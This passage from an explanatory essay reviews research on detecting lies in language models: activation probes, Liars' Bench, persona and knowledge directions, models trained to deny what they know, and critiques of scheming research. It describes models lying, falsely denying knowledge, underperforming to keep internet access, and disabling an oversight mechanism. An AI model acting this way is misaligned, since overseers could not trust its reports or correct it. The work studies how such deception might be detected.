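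Nyoma concludes that length does not explain the signature, but padding with a repeated word doesn't rule it out, because the repeated word adds rows that resemble each other, while the instructions in a lying prompt add varied ones. In the GPT-2 experiment, the trigger word made the lying prompts longer than the others, and Nyoma reports no correction for that. Padding also changed some results when Nyoma trained a probe on one family of models and tested it on another. A probe trained on Alibaba's Qwen ranked 96% of pairs from Microsoft's Phi-3 correctly before the padding and almost none afterwards. Nyoma calls the Phi-3 result unresolved.

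A bluffing game gives better evidence. The model had to either make up its own lie to win or tell the truth to help a teammate. The two prompts were nearly the same length, and the lie scored higher in all 35 pairs, so prompt length is a less likely explanation. The signature could still reflect an instruction to mislead rather than the lie itself. The experiments are also small, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters.

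### Lies that look exactly like the truth

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, is a harder test. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models produced themselves. A statement counts as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and the model's belief is defined as whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie.

The hardest lies to detect in the benchmark are false denials of knowledge. In these lies, a model that has correctly answered a question about a dangerous subject later says that it doesn't know the answer. Another model, or the same one on another question, may say the same words truthfully. One of the benchmark's probes ranked these lies as more deceptive than honest answers only 12% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

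Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried two kinds of direction on the benchmark. For the persona direction, they had each model play deceptive roles, such as someone managing a cover-up, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They subtracted the average activations for the honest roles from those for the deceptive ones. On three of the four models, the resulting direction worked better on unfamiliar kinds of lie than probes trained on a single kind. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked lies above honest answers 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the probes. It failed on the fourth model, Qwen, and getting Qwen to play the roles better didn't help.

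The persona directions, however, responded mostly to the wording of denials of knowledge rather than to whether the denials were false. One version flagged 88% of the false denials on Llama but also 95% of the honest ones, like a juror who distrusts everyone who says "I don't know."

Al Zami and colleagues derived the knowledge direction from 60 questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could. They followed every question with the same denial, so the difference in activations could not come from the reply. They then tested the direction on lies and honest denials with identical wording.

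| Model | Lie ranked above honest denial | Level that only 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen | 60% | 58% |
| Gemma | 59% | 62% |

The last column shows why 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so even a random direction can separate them by responding to the topic. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that their result is consistent with reading what a model knows but doesn't prove that the method does so. Gemma's result is based on only 34 lies, which is too few to show much. A stronger test would ask two copies of a model the same questions after only one copy had learned the answers.

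When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, none of their detectors caught more than 47% of the lies. An alarm from a detector that caught 47% would still be useful, since its likelihood ratio of 47 would raise a 10% suspicion of lying to 84%. Without an alarm, the suspicion would fall only to about 6%. But to set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, an auditor needs honest answers from the same situation, and she may not know which answers are honest.

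### How does anyone know that a model lied?

All these accuracy figures depend on knowing independently which statements were lies. An investigator of human lies can often find out what a suspect knew, for example because someone filmed her at the house or because she took part in a staged theft. But a model's false statement is a lie only if the model believes the statement is false, and that belief is part of what the detector is supposed to reveal.

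In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some result.

First, the behaviour may be a reflex. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably behaves more like the dog.

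Second, the model may be acting. In one test, the prompt describes the model as a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. The test would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character's lie, as a novelist does, rather than lying to anyone itself.

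Third, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, even though it readily dropped less plausible roles. Gemini may have believed that it was Qwen, in which case its false statement was not a lie.

The third problem weakens the Liars' Bench definition, which assumes that a belief expressed without pressure persists under pressure. It also affects Nyoma's experiments, because a model that says something false in a story may be following the story. Dingeto's test is less exposed to these problems because it measures only whether the model recognises an answer, and an actor can recognise the right answer while playing someone who gets it wrong.

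A model's written reasoning can help researchers label lies, because it sometimes includes a truth that the model's answer then contradicts. But this method finds only the lies that the model has spelled out in its reasoning. A detector could do well on those by responding to words about deception, and still fail on a model that never writes its plan down.

### Testing detectors on beliefs someone has checked

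Cooney and colleagues at AISI surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. Training a model to say that the sky is green may teach it to lie, but it may instead change what the model believes about the sky or make it produce the sentence automatically.

They therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check in other ways. Some had learned that the user was a woman and that they should deny knowing it. The researchers asked these models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's sex. A model that writes the feminine ending has used the information without being asked about it. The versions built on one Qwen model showed the expected belief in 60% of such tests, and those built on a newer Qwen model in 78%. An earlier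 model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

Detectors that had done well when models were instructed to lie did much worse on these lies, which models had been trained to tell. A balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Lies told under instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
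| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Formula based on unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

The second probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". When Cooney and colleagues put the same secret about the user's sex in a prompt to models that had not been trained to lie, this probe was right 85% of the time, so training probably caused most of its decline in accuracy. The other two probes did badly even on these models, so they already had trouble with this kind of lie. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 82% on lies from the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the belief.

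In tests on 31 models, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which gives some hope for future detectors. But the lies in those tests were told under instruction, and the trained models show that success on one kind of lie can't be assumed to carry over to another.

Testing these detectors is also circular in a way that better experiments can't entirely fix. To prove that a model believes something it denies, a researcher must already have some way of detecting the belief, so the tests leave out the best-hidden lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, though they may help an auditor decide where to look.

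### Chimpanzees and beliefs

A broader criticism is that claims about what models want or believe go beyond the evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were often attached to their animals and collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs. Nim may also have signed almost at random until someone gave him food.

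Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in some AI research, including a reliance on striking transcripts and a lack of control conditions. In one experiment, a model told to achieve its goal at all costs sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that the model was able to do so, but it is weaker evidence that it would do so without such an instruction.

The criticism mainly concerns behaviour, but it also applies to probes. Calling a direction "deception" does not show that it measures deception. The persona directions that tracked the words "I don't know" illustrate this problem. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

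One reply is that belief requires less than the critics suppose. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. On this view, stable dispositions are enough, and nobody has to decide whether the system is conscious. If a model uses feminine endings for the user, suggests products sold to women and adjusts medical advice to suit a woman, it believes in this sense that the user is a woman.

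Other philosophers think that a belief needs an internal structure that represents what the system believes. A huge table that listed a sensible reply to every possible question might behave as if it had beliefs, but nothing inside it would correspond to them, so a probe would have nothing to detect. Researchers can therefore accept Dennett's view of belief and still doubt that every belief has a readable signal.

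I think the dispositional view is the better basis for testing, because it makes clear what evidence would count and what a single false answer lacks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore checks stability by requiring a model to answer a neutral question consistently three times and then answer two questions about related details. If its answers conflict, a later false statement does not count as a lie. This check excludes models with no settled answer, but it doesn't exclude acting, since the secret-agent prompt comes from the same benchmark. Consistent answers to neutral questions also can't show that a belief persists after the prompt changes.

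### Knowledge and intent

Knowledge is easier to test than intent because someone can check an answer against the facts and a developer can control what a model learns. A convincing test of Dingeto's method would use many models, some trained on a set of invented facts and others that had never seen them. The builders would confirm that the first group could use the facts, then train some of those models to hide them and evade the probe. A separate team would then decide which models knew the facts, without being told how each had been trained.

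To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 5% of such models, the team would have to detect 59 out of 59, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. They would need about as many ignorant models to measure false alarms equally well. Thousands of answers from one model wouldn't be enough, because a method that works on that model may fail on another.

Intent also involves an aim. An investigator who knows what a person believes can often predict her actions from her aims, or infer her aims from her actions. With animals, investigators can usually assume an interest in food, safety, fighting or mating. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows which aims, if any, to assume for a language model, so an investigator may have to infer both its beliefs and its aims from the same behaviour. In a conversation, the model's only actions are further statements. An agent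 that uses tools provides more evidence, because its actions can contradict what it says.

The model described earlier answers fewer chemistry questions correctly when it reads that high scorers will lose internet access. A probe might show that it recognises the correct answers to the questions it gets wrong. That would establish hidden knowledge, but not that the model is trying to keep its internet access, because it might have learned to give wrong answers whenever a prompt mentions losing access.

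An investigator could separate these explanations by reversing the consequences and telling the model that low scorers will lose access. A model that is protecting its access should now do its best, while one that underperforms by reflex should keep giving wrong answers. She could then offer other ways of keeping access, such as editing a settings file, and check whether the model uses them and stops underperforming once its access is safe. If the same aim predicted the model's choices in many situations she had not used to form the hypothesis, it would be reasonable to say the model had that aim, at least in situations like those.

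A probe could strengthen this evidence if its reading changed with the aim and if altering the corresponding activations changed the model's choices as predicted. None of the experiments above shows this for a hidden aim. An accurate lie detector could also miss a hidden aim. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that pursues a harmful aim without being aware of it. Such a model could honestly deny having the aim, so an investigator would have to look for it in the model's behaviour.
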